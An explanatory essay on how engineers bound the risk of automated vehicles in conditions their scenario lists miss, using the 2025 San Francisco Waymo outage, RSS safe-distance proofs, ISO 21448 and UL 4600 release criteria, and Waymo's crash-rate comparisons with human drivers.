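On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo had 829 driverless taxis in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m.

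Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights and designs its cars to treat them as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases a car requests confirmation from a remote human assistant and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages.

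The company's filing to the Commission shows how the day unfolded, as do the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), submitted on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first signal failures |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation where the outage began and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
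| About 15:00 | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the most reports about driverless cars |

Waymo logged 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, so the city calculates that up to 64 required someone to fetch the car. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city identified 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent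 more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold.

Both sets of figures are incomplete. The city believes its staff under-reported incidents because they had more urgent work, and admits it can't always separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. The company later published the total, but the city still has no access to the location and duration of each stop.

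A precaution that is safe for one car can fail for a fleet, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose Waymo's assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. If each of the 829 cars asks for help once every 30 minutes, they send about 28 requests a minute and hardly ever wait. If the need for help doubles, so that each car needs it again 15 minutes after its last answer, the assistants can keep only 40 × 15 = 600 cars moving. At any moment the other 229, more than a quarter of the fleet, are stopped in the queue, where each car waits nearly six minutes.

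Mobile phone networks also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). This may have made the delays worse, though Waymo attributes them to the number of requests. The draft of ISO 34503 does include connectivity as an attribute, but an ODD that describes only a car's surroundings leaves out the length of the queue for remote assistance. A car at a dark signal then has the same description whether an assistant is free or 200 other cars are ahead of it in the queue, even though it would drive on within seconds in the first case and block the junction in the second.

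The fallback also assumed that a car can safely stop when it is uncertain, which could no longer be relied on. Stopping is usually safe, but a stationary car can delay an ambulance, and many stationary cars can trap one another. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and suggests that such a jam may be hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent. Even Waymo's order to pull over and park required a free space at the kerb.

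None of this proves that the event was impossible to list. Waymo called the combination of circumstances a "novel challenge", but the city replied that widespread power failures and earthquakes are certain to happen and that operators must plan for them. The city has the better argument. Its dispatchers had already had trouble getting an effective response from the hotline in June 2025, and Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the December event looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as having a blackout. These useful repairs amount to adding a missing dimension after the event.

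### Adding probabilities to a domain

A restricted list can still give a misleading test result if it treats rare and common conditions alike. Wiesbrock's example is a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who swaps those numbers gets 86%. If Germany has four cats for every three dogs, the correct accuracy there is 90.7%.

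Wiesbrock therefore attaches probabilities to the ontology that describes an ODD. The ontology divides each attribute into classes, such as weak, moderate and strong wind, and each combination of classes is an "abstract test case". There are too many combinations to assign every probability by hand, so the modeller specifies a distribution for each attribute and simple functions for how attributes depend on one another, for example that temperatures are higher in summer. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

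To create a test, a computer draws a combination according to these probabilities and picks concrete values within its classes, such as an exact radius for a "very curved" piece of track. The share of failed tests then estimates how often the system would fail in operation. To estimate a failure rate of about p̂ to within ±d, the engineers need roughly

n ≥ (z/d)² p̂

tests, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose they must show that the shuttle fails in fewer than one situation in 1,000, and it actually fails in one in 2,000. With p̂ = 0.0005 and d = 0.0004, they need about 12,000 tests. This gives them a reason to stop testing that a full grid of 1,800 passes did not.

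An average failure rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Wiesbrock describes a system that fails to detect light-skinned people on the track once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which might meet the requirement. He proposes restricting the distribution to each group and requiring the same reliability there as well as overall. Engineers can do this only for groups that the ontology distinguishes.

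Wiesbrock also recommends dividing the classes until the system is likely to have the same failure rate throughout each one. This is a statistical version of safety-sufficiency, and he admits that it can hardly be achieved systematically with realistic resources. If the failure rate varies within a class, the overall estimate can still be accurate as long as the concrete tests in each class resemble real operation. But if the simulator draws every "dry day" with the sun high, the tests will miss the glare failures, however accurately the model predicts the number of dry days.

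The method also assumes that the ontology covers the ODD completely. The probabilities of the listed classes add up to 1, which leaves nothing for unlisted situations. If these make up a share u of real operation, the true failure rate is

(1 − u) p + u q,

where p is the failure rate in listed situations and q the rate in unlisted ones. The tests estimate only p. Wiesbrock mentions a system that should miss at most one person on the track in a million. Suppose unlisted situations make up one encounter in 10,000, and the system misses the person in 1% of them. Then uq is already one in a million, so the system would have to be perfect in every listed situation. More tests drawn from the model can't reveal u, so the engineers have to estimate it from recordings of real operation.

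## Lists that are complete by construction

A list of weather conditions or road users can miss an entry because nobody knows everything the world contains. Engineers can avoid this by dividing up something whose full range they know. Every collision happens at some impact speed, for example, so the entries "below 10 km/h" and "10 km/h or faster" cover all collisions, including those with vehicles not yet invented. An "anything else" entry would also make a list complete, but the two speed entries specify what they cover, and engineers can measure which one applies.

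Researchers have applied this idea to harms, physical causes, the distances between road users, the ways road users move around one another, and camera images. In each case, engineers still have to solve a large part of the safety problem by other means.

### A budget for each kind of harm

The hazard analysis that ISO 26262 prescribes combines each possible malfunction with each situation in which it could cause an accident. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, argue that this doesn't suit automated driving, because the number of situations is virtually infinite and the vehicle's decisions affect which of them it meets. If the vehicle is designed to treat braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, it will drive so that it very rarely needs more than 4 m/s². Its designers therefore can't look up in advance how often it will need to brake hard.

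Warg and colleagues start from harm instead. Their "quantitative risk norm" defines classes of consequence, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and sets a maximum frequency for each. The engineers then divide all possible incidents into types that don't overlap and leave nothing out, for example by who is involved and how fast the impact is. Let f(j,k) be how often incidents of type k lead to consequence j, and F(j) the limit for that consequence. The requirement is

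f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) < F(j) for every consequence j.

Suppose the shuttle's norm covers only collisions with people outside vehicles. In this example, which uses invented figures, 70% of collisions below 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% cause severe ones. At higher speeds, 50% cause light injuries, 46% severe injuries and 4% deaths. The engineers could then divide the budget as follows, with all figures per million hours of operation.

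| Incident type | Collisions allowed | Light injuries | Severe injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact below 10 km/h | 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Impact at 10 km/h or faster | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| Total | | 2.2 | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| Limit | | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |

Each incident type becomes a safety goal. For the faster impacts, the goal is to hit people less than 0.2 times per million hours, whatever the cause. Warg and colleagues add an ethical condition, writing that it would hardly be acceptable to meet the total by assigning all the tolerated deaths to children because children are harder to avoid.

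A budget divided by cause isn't complete by construction. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes splitting a limit of one failure in a billion hours across k failure modes of an emergency braking system, weighting each by how often the vehicle meets the condition. If glare isn't one of the k modes, a crash in glare counts against no budget, although the risk norm would still count it as a collision.

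However, the norm is exhaustive only for the harms its makers thought of as incidents. The stopped Waymo car that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes in San Francisco hit nobody, so the delay would fall under neither row of the table. Warg and colleagues do include near misses, such as driving faster than 10 km/h within a metre of a person, and incidents the vehicle induces between other road users, though they concede that induced incidents may be harder to define clearly.

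The engineers still have to show that the shuttle meets the limits. To show from operation alone that fast impacts happen less than 0.2 times per million hours, they would need 15 million hours without one, according to the rule of three. That would take 100 shuttles about 17 years, running continuously. Otherwise, the engineers have to analyse what causes such impacts. Warg and colleagues explicitly move this analysis of scenarios into the "solution domain", the stage at which engineers design a vehicle to meet the goals, so the open-world problem moves to that stage too.

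*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) shows how facts about the world return to the argument. It calculates the highest acceptable probability of an impact per encounter with a pedestrian by dividing the average time between encounters by the minimum allowed time between accidents. If the shuttle meets ten pedestrians an hour, it may hit one at 10 km/h or faster in at most one encounter in 50 million. The figure of ten an hour has to come from data on the town, but it also depends on the design, because exposure to a scenario can depend heavily on the system's own strategic decisions, such as which street it takes (*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, 2023).

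### Causes derived from physics

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) tries to make the list of causes finite as well. It divides the driving task into three steps and works out from physical principles what can disturb each one. The Association considers it unrealistic to classify the driving environment instead, because the combinations of natural phenomena and traffic are effectively infinite.

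| Step | Physical basis of the disturbance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How each sensor works: visible light for a camera, radio waves for radar, infrared light for lidar | Overexposed camera image |
| Decision | Geometry of the road, and the positions and movements of other road users | A car cutting in |
| Operation | Forces on the vehicle and its tyres | Side wind, wet road |

The idea is that an outside condition can make the vehicle crash only by corrupting what it senses, getting in its way or changing how it moves. Rain is therefore listed by its effects, as weaker sensor signals in the first row and a loss of friction in the third, rather than as one value on a list of weather conditions.

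This method would have found the shuttle's missing condition, low sun. The framework's camera scenarios include overexposure, which follows from how a camera records light. Low sun, its reflection off a wet road and a welder's torch can all overexpose an image, so an engineer who asks what too much light does to a camera doesn't have to remember low sun. Similarly, the formula for braking distance doesn't require a list of slippery substances.

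The Association calls the resulting set of scenarios finite and "systematically comprehensive". Physics supports a short list of sensor mechanisms, but people have to work out what they are and can overlook one. This is presumably why the Association also checks traffic and accident data for significant omissions. The framework has also expanded from covering only controlled-access highways, adding vehicles on ordinary roads in 2023 and scenarios for pedestrians in 2026.

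The set is comprehensive only for accidents that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable, a limit that the Association takes from a United Nations working group on vehicle regulations. The Association leaves unforeseeable events out of the evaluation but recommends collecting them to improve later systems. It also excludes situations in which a danger exists but hasn't yet materialised, such as following a vehicle whose cargo looks likely to fall. A car behind a truck with ice on its roof would be in the same situation. The Association argues that anticipating such dangers is a matter of competition between manufacturers, so a uniform test would be inappropriate. This may be sensible for a common standard, but it leaves each manufacturer to find these cases alone.

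ISO 34502, *Road vehicles* (2022), includes a similar physics-based method in an annex and applies only to limited-access highways. It covers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but leaves a machine-learning algorithm's errors in classifying detected objects to a separate analysis of the particular system. A regulator can therefore apply the same scenarios to many vehicles without knowing how each one works inside.

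The omission matters because a learned detector can make mistakes even on a sharp, well-exposed image, such as one of a pedestrian in a carnival costume. The queue for remote assistance that stranded cars in San Francisco also has no obvious place in the three steps, because a slow answer from an assistant is not a sensor problem, a traffic situation or a force on the tyres.

### Safe and unsafe distances

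Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, classifies the distance between two road users at any moment as either safe or unsafe, with no third case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, reject the alternative of enumerating every driving scenario in the world, because they find the arguments for generalising from tested scenarios to similar ones "weak at best".

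Take a shuttle that follows a car. The distance is safe if the shuttle can avoid a collision even when the car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules allow for. The smallest safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the rear vehicle's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the hardest that the front vehicle may brake. With both vehicles at 25 km/h, ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the distance is about 8.6 metres.

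The proof that the shuttle never hits the car from behind is an induction over time.

1. The shuttle starts to drive only when the distance is safe.
2. While the distance stays safe there is no collision, because the distance has to become unsafe before the two vehicles can touch.
3. When the distance becomes unsafe, the shuttle makes a "proper response". It accelerates by no more than a during the response time and then brakes by at least b. The formula guarantees that this is enough.
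4. The response ends when the distance is safe again or the shuttle has stopped. If it has stopped, it waits until the distance is safe. Steps 2 to 4 then apply again.

When several vehicles are nearby, the shuttle calculates a limit for each one separately and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules so that these limits don't conflict. If the rules also required the shuttle to speed up when a vehicle approaches fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one vehicle and brake for another.

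They then extend the definitions to sideways movement, junctions, roundabouts, car parks without lanes, and pedestrians, aiming to cover all types of road. They conclude that if everybody follows the rules, there will be no accidents. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the rules were not formalised in logic, so nobody could formally derive their consequences, and supplies a logic of obligations and permissions for them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem-proving program KeYmaera X to check the part about following and braking in a lane, and confirms that no collisions occur. The mathematics is therefore sound for at least that part, but the assumptions that connect it to a real road are doubtful.

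**Other road users.** Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that if the car ahead brakes harder than B, the proof no longer holds and there might be an accident. Setting B to infinity would remove the assumption by treating every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. A slow shuttle could work with such a pessimistic assumption, because at 25 km/h it raises the safe distance only from 8.6 to 11.6 metres. At 120 km/h, the same figures give an increase from 95 to 164 metres, which would make normal motorway traffic impossible.

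Even infinite B doesn't cover objects that arrive from above. The induction requires a moment when the distance is still safe and the shuttle can begin to respond. If a ladder falls from scaffolding and lands five metres ahead, there is no such moment, because the shuttle needs up to 11.6 metres to stop.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would answer that the shuttle didn't cause that accident. They promise that the vehicle will not be to blame for a collision, but not that mixed traffic will be free of collisions, since a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the drivers around it choose to hit it. In one of their examples, a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light, too close for the car to stop, and the car is not responsible. Warg and colleagues object that RSS considers neither how often incidents happen nor how severe they are, though they accept that it could be part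 of a solution. Injuries matter to someone choosing a speed limit for the shuttle, regardless of who is at fault.

RSS allows different braking values for wet roads, ice and snow, but the vehicle has to select the right one. If spilled diesel limits the shuttle's braking to 1 m/s² and the car ahead is already past the spill, the safe distance is about 32 metres. A shuttle that keeps only 8.6 metres is applying the formula with the wrong braking value.

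The proof covers planning and assumes the car knows the positions and speeds of other road users. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing errors separately, by using at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. They estimate that, with this design, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to support a limit of one death per billion hours of driving.

A simplified calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each miss a dangerous object in one hour out of 30,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. But if just 1% of the camera's failures come from a condition that also defeats the radar, both fail together about once in 3 million hours, which is 300 times as often. To rule out such a condition, engineers need to know what the two systems have in common,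 and they can't assume they have thought of everything.

### Every possible camera image

Since the shuttle's software receives only digital readings, its possible inputs form a finite list, as the earlier calculation for greyscale images showed. For a colour image with a million pixels and 24 bits per pixel, the number of entries is

(2²⁴)^1,000,000 = 2^24,000,000 ≈ 10^7,224,720.

Anything that reaches the software, whether a horse, a glare spot or a vehicle from 2040, does so as one of the images on this list. The list is therefore complete, and compiling it requires no knowledge of traffic.

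A list of every possible image is also impossible to test. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe were a computer that had checked a billion billion images a second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered about one image in 10^7,224,604. Nearly all the images are coloured noise that no camera will ever record. Engineers can't restrict the test to realistic images, because to identify them they would need a description of everything that can appear in front of the camera, which is the list they were unable to write in the first place.

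Unlimited computing power wouldn't make the list a complete test either, because a program can generate every image but not the safe action for each. A single image of a cyclist doesn't show whether she is moving. A sequence of ten images helps with this, but it multiplies the exponent in the number of possible inputs by ten and still doesn't reveal black ice that looks like a wet road. If the engineers had the right action for every input, they would already have a complete driving program and could install it in place of the one under test.

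### Testing a claim of completeness

Some of the same logic can apply to scenario catalogues. Glasmacher and colleagues set out what must be shown before a catalogue can be called complete, then apply this to recorded traffic. They call the concept behind a catalogue sufficiently complete for a given use if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations. They keep this yes-or-no question separate from coverage, which is the measurable share. A catalogue can have the right categories but too few examples of them in the data, or plenty of examples but a missing category.

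Their argument is a diagram that breaks the claim "the scenario concept is complete" into smaller claims, each with a strategy and evidence. For each strategy, they state a counter-hypothesis, for example that some interaction between two road users fits none of the categories, and look for evidence for or against it rather than trying to prove the strategy directly. One clear example would show that the concept is incomplete. Critics therefore have a specific claim to test, which they wouldn't have if an expert simply vouched for the concept.

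The categories in the trial are "base scenarios", elementary interactions between the vehicle under test and one other road user, such as following a vehicle ahead or following one through a left turn. An ontology generates them from mutually exclusive properties. Glasmacher and colleagues applied detection rules for these categories to inD, a set of drone recordings of 13,499 trajectories at four urban junctions. They found 59,253 base scenarios, with at least one assigned to every second of the recordings.

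This result is informative only because the rules define each category by what happens in it, so a strange manoeuvre can fail every rule and leave seconds unassigned. A category such as "not following" would have reduced the unassigned seconds to zero for any traffic.

The test is still fairly lenient. Each second counts as assigned if at least one base scenario applies, so a second in which a shuttle follows a bus could pass even if the rules miss a child running beside it. Glasmacher and colleagues also checked whether they could reconstruct the recorded movements from each scenario's parameters. The deviations were small, but the researchers write that nobody can judge whether such deviations are acceptable without simulating a specific system.

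They acknowledge that four junctions are "far away from completeness for a reasonable ODD". A single example in the data can confirm a counter-hypothesis, but the data can refute it only for the junctions and hours that were recorded. The result may also stop holding when new types of road user or new road layouts appear, so they recommend comparing it regularly with fresh data.

The most important limit is that they excluded perception, assuming a system for which only the movements of other road users matter. A drone recording shows that a cyclist crossed the junction, but not what she looked like to a camera on the shuttle with the sun behind her. The trial therefore supports the claim that the categories cover how people move at these junctions, but it leaves out the glare, costumes and misread objects that make a list for a camera-based shuttle so hard to finish.

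### Differences inside a class

In all these methods, the classes are broad enough to include conditions that nobody has named, so they also contain situations with different outcomes. Suppose the shuttle fails to detect a crossing cyclist in a carnival costume and hits her at 15 km/h.

| What the list contains | Where the costumed cyclist belongs | A case in the same class that ends well |
|---|---|---|
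| Harms | Collision with a person at 10 km/h or faster | None, because the class is defined by the outcome |
| Physical causes | Crossing cyclist, no sensor disturbance | A cyclist in ordinary clothes |
| Distances | Cyclist closer than the safe distance | A cyclist at the same distance whom the shuttle detects |
| Camera images | One particular image | The same image, but the cyclist stops by herself |
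| Base scenarios | Crossing paths | A cyclist in ordinary clothes |

Every list has a place for the cyclist. The list of harms even has her in a class where every case has the same outcome, but an engineer can't use that class to choose a test because the engineer only learns after the crash that the cyclist belongs in it. The other lists also cover every case, but that coverage isn't enough to establish safety.

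The engineers could divide "crossing paths" into cyclists in ordinary clothes and cyclists in costume. That fixes the list for costumes, but the finer classes need more data, and the engineers can make the division only after someone has thought of costumes. Each such division adds a feature of the world, and these methods were meant to avoid having to choose which features to add. Coarse classes therefore make a list exhaustive by postponing the search for the differences that matter.

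The postponement does no harm if the system behaves uniformly within each class. Hungar's *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage* describes a way to start from finitely many parameterised scenarios and show that a limited selection of tests is enough. The method requires "reasonable assumptions" about the system's inner workings.

Two common assumptions of this kind are false for many current systems. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call a driving system "rational" if passing a difficult test implies passing the easier ones. A shuttle that stops for a car pulling out 15 metres ahead should also stop for one 20 metres ahead, but it might drive on because the gap is longer. They call a system "determinate" if completing a manoeuvre from one state implies that it can also complete it from any state along the way. They tested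 eight openly available driving systems, and most lacked these properties. When a system lacks them, a pass in one scenario is weak evidence about how it will perform in similar scenarios, even when a list puts them in the same class.

Li and colleagues recommend building future systems to have both properties, which would make broad classes much more useful. For planning, a fixed braking rule like the one in RSS should come close to having both, because it always brakes when the distance is unsafe. But the shuttle applies the rule to the distance its sensors and learned detector estimate, and a detector that finds a cyclist at 15 metres may still miss her at 20.

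## Accepting and monitoring the residual risk

Since the detector may miss a cyclist for reasons nobody has listed, the engineers could stop trying to finish the list and argue that the harm from its gaps is small enough to accept. Safety rules allow this: ISO 21448 requires the absence of *unreasonable* risk, not of all risk, and de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) note in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* that the European Commission put the same condition into its draft rules for highly automated vehicles. The list then only has to be risk-bounded, but the engineers need a numerical estimate of the harm from its gaps.

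### Release under ISO 21448 and UL 4600

ISO 21448 distinguishes an acceptance criterion, which expresses how much risk is reasonable, from a validation target, a value that developers use to argue that they meet the criterion. Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's own example, an automatic emergency braking system that may brake for no reason and cause the car behind to hit it. Such braking must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between those collisions is

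B = M / A,

where M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A is the yearly number of rear-end collisions. If the cars in some country drive 600 billion km a year and have 200,000 such collisions, B is 3 million km. By the rule of three, a test fleet that drives 9 million km without a single false braking shows with 95% confidence that the system meets the criterion.

This calculation includes unlisted conditions. If the car brakes unnecessarily, the testers count one event, whether the cause was a road sign or something nobody has heard of. But they count only the hazardous behaviours they have identified, and they need a separate calculation for each. A car that blocks an ambulance can still pass if nobody wrote a criterion for that behaviour.

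Developers can also split the overall criterion into targets for classes of scenario, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends. This makes failures easier to trace, but the result again depends on the list, because a cause that nobody identified has no class and no target. A system may also meet its target in one condition and miss it in another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reviews earlier work on such targets and finds none that examines this possibility.

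After testing known and unknown scenarios, the developers review all the evidence and recommend for or against release. ISO 21448 then requires them to monitor the vehicles in the field, which includes checking whether their estimate of the residual risk was accurate.

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless products that Koopman helped to write, requires developers to present a safety case instead of setting a numerical limit on risk. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use, and an independent assessor examines it. Developers also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits that show whether a claim in the argument still holds. For instance, the claim that the shuttle detects cyclists in good time might have a limit on how often the shuttle brakes hard for one. If the shuttle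 exceeds that limit, the engineers have to re-examine the claim, even if they don't yet know the cause.

### What "reasonably foreseeable" excuses

In the definitions that Putze quotes from ISO 21448, "reasonably foreseeable" describes misuse by people, not weather or traffic, so the phrase does not excuse developers from everything they failed to list. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, applies the phrase more widely: the system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The Japanese manufacturers' framework also limits its scenarios to those that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

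An unlisted condition can still be foreseeable if a competent developer should have thought of it, even though this team didn't. The NTSB held that Uber should have anticipated people crossing the road away from crosswalks, and San Francisco's agencies said much the same to Waymo about power failures. The shuttle's engineers would struggle to argue that a low sun was unforeseeable.

How far an accident can be excused as unforeseeable depends on how broadly it is described. Hardly anyone would predict a traveller on a motorised suitcase, but anyone could predict a slow, unprotected person on unfamiliar wheels. Someone has to choose a description between full detail, which makes every accident unforeseeable, and "something solid in the way", which makes almost every accident foreseeable. The engineers face a similar choice when they decide how finely to divide their types of scenario.

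Foreseeability also concerns blame for a single accident, whereas an acceptance criterion limits the total harm from all accidents. If the heavy-tail argument is right, a company could be blameless in each of a thousand unforeseeable accidents and still run vehicles that hurt more people than human drivers do.

### Why a crash rate includes unlisted conditions

The rate at which a vehicle harms people is the sum of two parts,

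λ = λ(listed) + λ(unlisted).

The risk from listed conditions can't be negative, so an upper limit on the total risk is also an upper limit on the risk from unlisted conditions. If the engineers can show that the shuttle injures fewer than one person per 100,000 hours, then the rate of injuries from unlisted conditions is also below that limit. The engineers don't have to name these conditions or divide them into types.

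The limit applies only to recorded harm, and only to the vehicles and surroundings in the record. Establishing it for deaths would take far more driving than a hundred shuttles could do, but the largest driverless fleet now drives far enough for a useful comparison of less serious crashes.

### The crash record of a driverless fleet

*Traffic Injury Prevention* published Waymo's own study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Its human benchmarks come from state mileage data and police-reported crashes. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a third comparison, based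 on insurance claims.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's study | 56.7 million | Crashes with an injury | 79% fewer |
| Waymo's study | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes with an injury | 81% fewer |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims for property damage | 88% fewer |
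| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims for bodily injury | 92% fewer |

The first figure comes from Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) and the second from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The IIHS figures are in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

IIHS counted 64 police-reportable Waymo crashes, compared with 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles of human driving, according to Collision Repair Mag. The rates are 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If crashes happen independently and the human rate is exact, the 95% confidence interval for how much lower Waymo's crash rate is than the human rate is about 60% to 76%.

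This is strong evidence that a vehicle can be safer than human drivers on average even though its makers' list of test conditions is incomplete. Waymo recalled software twice in 2024 because it had handled some conditions badly, and crashes from such conditions count towards the total if the police would have recorded them.

The evidence is weaker on other questions that matter to a release decision. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study and that they often drive empty. An empty car has no passengers to injure, so the injury figure may make the software look safer than it is.

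Americans have roughly 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would expect about 0.6 in 50 million. A fleet with the same death rate would have about a 55% chance of no deaths over that distance. EVwire reports a later update from Waymo, which covers more than 220 million miles to March 2026 and claims 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, a reduction of 45. Those figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 48 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 82% to 99%, and the category combines deaths with serious injuries.

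In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the study's average human rate, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance. The Austin result is therefore very weak evidence either way, as early results from every new city will be.

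The IIHS results are based on crashes from 2021 to 2024, according to Smart Cities Dive. A software update in 2026 could introduce a weakness that those results would not show.

If an event affects the whole fleet at once about every ten years, a four-year record has about a two-in-three chance of containing none (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67). The San Francisco power failure happened after the study period. Even a longer study would have largely missed its effects, because the study counts crashes and the stopped cars mostly caused delays.

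### Combining scenario tests with road miles

A small fleet can't produce this kind of record before release, so researchers try to estimate a similar figure from scenario tests and a modest amount of road data. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) state in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that the residual risk is still unknown even after scenario tests reach 100% coverage, because coverage doesn't measure how often the vehicle will fail in operation.

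They define the quantity of interest as θ, the probability that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. With n classes of scenario,

θ = θ₁Op₁ + θ₂Op₂ + … + θₙOpₙ,

where Opᵢ is the share of operation that belongs to class i and θᵢ is the probability of failure within it. The formula is correct if the classes cover all of operation. But Zhao and colleagues define them over the parameters that describe the scenarios, so a horse that the parameters can't describe has no term. Glare affects θᵢ for "bicycle on a dry day", but the estimate includes it only if some of the tests do.

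They also compare how well random road testing and scenario testing find faults. Suppose a fault makes the shuttle fail in one situation in 10,000, and all these failures belong to a class that makes up one situation in 1,000. A thousand random situations on the road would miss the fault about 90% of the time. Now suppose the engineers instead run ten simulated tests in each of 100 classes, including the faulty one, for the same total. A tenth of the situations in the faulty class end in failure, so ten tests there miss the fault only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). But if the fault appears only in glare and the simulator can't produce glare, every scenario test misses it, while the road tests still have about a 10% chance of finding it.

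Scenario tests can also find many faults that hardly matter. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a hundred of those faults may improve safety less than repairing one that causes failures often.

One proposed method for checking a simulator is to compare its failure rate with the rate on the road. In a worked example, the vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%. An improved simulator gives 58 in 2,000, or 2.9%, and passes because the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points with 95% confidence. The engineers then run 50,000 simulations and get a narrow interval for the failure rate, from about 2.7% to 3.0%.

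That interval describes the simulator, but the measured road rate of 3.4% lies outside it. Zhao and colleagues say the engineers still need evidence that the simulator matches real operation. They also warn that if failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none. A simulator without glare would then agree perfectly with a road test on cloudy days.

#### Confidence limits on an estimated risk

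De Gelder and Op den Camp examine how uncertain limited data make such an estimate. They multiply the number of scenarios of a given type per hour by the probability of a crash in each. They then use bootstrapping, redrawing the recorded scenarios at random many times to see how much the crash probability depends on the particular recordings.

Their data come from 20 drivers who each drove a 50 km route six times, for a total of 63 hours. They simulated a simple adaptive cruise controller, with no human driver to intervene, in three types of scenario.

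| Scenario type | Scenarios per hour | Crash probability | Crashes per hour | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slows down | 20.6 | 0.0073 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 4.7 | 0.0019 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Approaching a slower vehicle | 4.6 | 0.0092 | 0.043 | 0.024 |

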